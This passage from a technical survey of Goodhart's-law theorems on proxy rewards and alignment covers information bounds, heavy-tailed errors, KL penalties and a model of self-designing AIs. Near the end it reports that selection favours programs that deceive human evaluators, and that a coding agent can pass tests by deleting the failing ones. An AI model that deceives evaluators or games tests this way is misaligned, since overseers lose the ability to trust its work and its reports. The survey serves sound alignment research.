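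$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average true reward from optimising the best random reward, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these averages. Dividing by $p$ reflects the need for a contingency plan. If each outcome is available in only one in a thousand environments, designers have to identify about a thousand good outcomes before they can expect one to be available.

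With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take billions of comparisons.

The paper suggests a much larger figure for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. The formula gives a figure that large only if $\varepsilon$ is extremely small, since even with $\varepsilon = 10^{-100}$ the expression in brackets is only about 165 bits.

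The theorem doesn't need smoothness, but it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, even when the outcomes are similar. Learning that one outcome is good therefore doesn't help predict the reward of any other. If similar outcomes have similar rewards, designers can specify many at once. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes with equal rewards into cells, and $p$ then becomes the chance of reaching a cell.

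The paper argues that this changes little, because similar outcomes are probably available in the same environments. If a cell's outcomes are always available together, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each available independently in one environment out of a million. The agent can then reach the cell in 63% of environments, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. The paper's assumption is plausible for outcomes that differ only in small details, but less so for a broad category such as "the power grid keeps running", which an agent can achieve in many unrelated ways.

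In this model, as in the spike example, limited optimisation can help. A third theorem shows that for any positive amount of information, some proxy with some strength of KL penalty does better than acting without knowledge. The theorem assumes only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that there is some variation among the best uninformed policies.

### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law can also depend on how often a proxy measure is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error. They keep only options whose measure exceeds some level $m$ and study how the goal changes as $m$ rises. In most of their theorems, the error is independent of the goal.

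The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare (the tail of the error). For comparison, suppose the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each kind of error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between measure and goal is then 0.94 in all three cases. For the power law, the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.5}$.

| Keep options with a measure above | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
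|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

An option with a goal of 1 needs an error above 9 to reach a measure of 10, and an option with a goal of 0 needs an error above 10. Under the power law, an error above 10 is 77% as likely as one above 9, so a high measure is almost no evidence about the goal. Under the exponential distribution it is 0.005% as likely, and under the normal distribution far less than that. Under the power law, selecting harder eventually lowers the average goal back towards the 0.5 we would get by choosing at random.

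If the goal and the error both have heavy tails, the proxy's reliability depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's is heavier, very high proxy scores mostly come from very good options, and the proxy becomes more reliable.

In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang tested 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm with a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations change users' tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest score any version achieved on the goal was 56,539. They acknowledge that this is a toy model with chosen parameters.

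*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) covers cases where the error depends on the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, strong selection still improves the goal without limit. In another example, large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to 0. The average goal then falls roughly as $m^{-(b-1)}$, where a larger $b$ means the error has a lighter tail. Raising $m$ tenfold divides the average goal by 100 when $b = 3$ and by 10,000 when $b = 5$, so a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster here. An evaluator who measures only the tail of the error could draw the wrong conclusion.

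A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof by Kwa and others (2024) that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies combine an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small penalty and a low true reward. Under the power law above, if a policy moves 1% of its probability to the outputs with the largest errors, which the reference model produces only once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the KL divergence is only about 0.4. The average proxy reward rises by more than 60,000, although the other 99% of the outputs are no better than before.

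These theorems concern the distribution of errors over options and don't require the error to be smooth. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, an error proportional to $x^{-0.4}$ follows the same power law, even though it has derivatives of every order on the open interval. A Lipschitz bound helps more here than it did against spikes. On a bounded space it also bounds the error, so the tail ends at a finite value. If the options are normally distributed with a fixed spread in each direction, the tail of a Lipschitz error is no heavier than a normal one, regardless of the number of dimensions.

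### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies selection among many programs instead of optimisation by one agent. Each program designs successors, and people decide how much computing power its descendants get, which Harris calls the program's fitness. The possible programs form a countably infinite tree, since a design never recurs.

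Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program has only one possible successor, fitness can follow any sequence, including one that falls to zero. Harris proves that fitness concentrates on the highest reachable level if it is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself.

People care about utility, which may be only partly predictable from fitness. According to Harris, if utility is bounded below, it converges to the value that maximal fitness predicts. Without a lower bound, the outcome can be catastrophic even though fitness reaches its maximum. Suppose that after $t$ generations a share $1/t$ of programs is still unusual. If their utility can't be lower than $-100$, they reduce the average by at most about $100/t$, which shrinks to zero. But if their utility is $-t^2$, they contribute $-t$ to the average, which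 falls without limit.

A kind of continuity also matters when programs approach maximal fitness without reaching it. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and fitness along the best line of successors approaches 2 but never reaches it. Fitness alone determines the eventual utility only if the average utility at a given fitness converges as fitness approaches 2. If the average at each fitness kept jumping between two values, average utility might never converge.

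Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection favours programs that are both capable and deceptive. He suggests basing fitness on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for persuading evaluators, but an objective task is still a proxy. For example, a coding agent can pass a test suite by deleting the failing tests.

### The assumptions compared

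All these results assume that the agent, or the selection process, has a single number to maximise, so they don't directly cover the strict priorities and incomplete preferences described earlier.

| Result | Inputs | Regularity assumed | Does the conclusion survive without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | lists of real-valued attributes | continuous, strictly increasing functions and a compactness condition | not always: it can fail if attributes change in steps, the proxy has a ceiling or compactness fails |
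| One wrong state (Cross and colleagues) | a finite set of states | none | yes |
| One wrong peak (Cross and colleagues) | points in a cube | continuous functions | yes, and a Lipschitz bound excludes such proxies only in a few dimensions |
| Wrong trade-offs (Cross and colleagues) | lists of real-valued attributes | continuous, strictly increasing functions and bounded feasible values | yes without continuity, and a Lipschitz bound doesn't exclude such proxies |
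| Information needed for a safe proxy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*) | countable outcomes | bounded rewards, independent across outcomes | the requirement can shrink greatly if similar outcomes have similar rewards |
| Heavy-tailed errors (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Majka and El-Mhamdi) | any set of options | particular distributions of goal and error | smoothness isn't needed, but the result changes with the tails and with how the error depends on the goal |
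| Self-designing AIs (Harris) | countable programs | bounded fitness, and utility bounded below | no: without the lower bound on utility, the outcome can be catastrophic |
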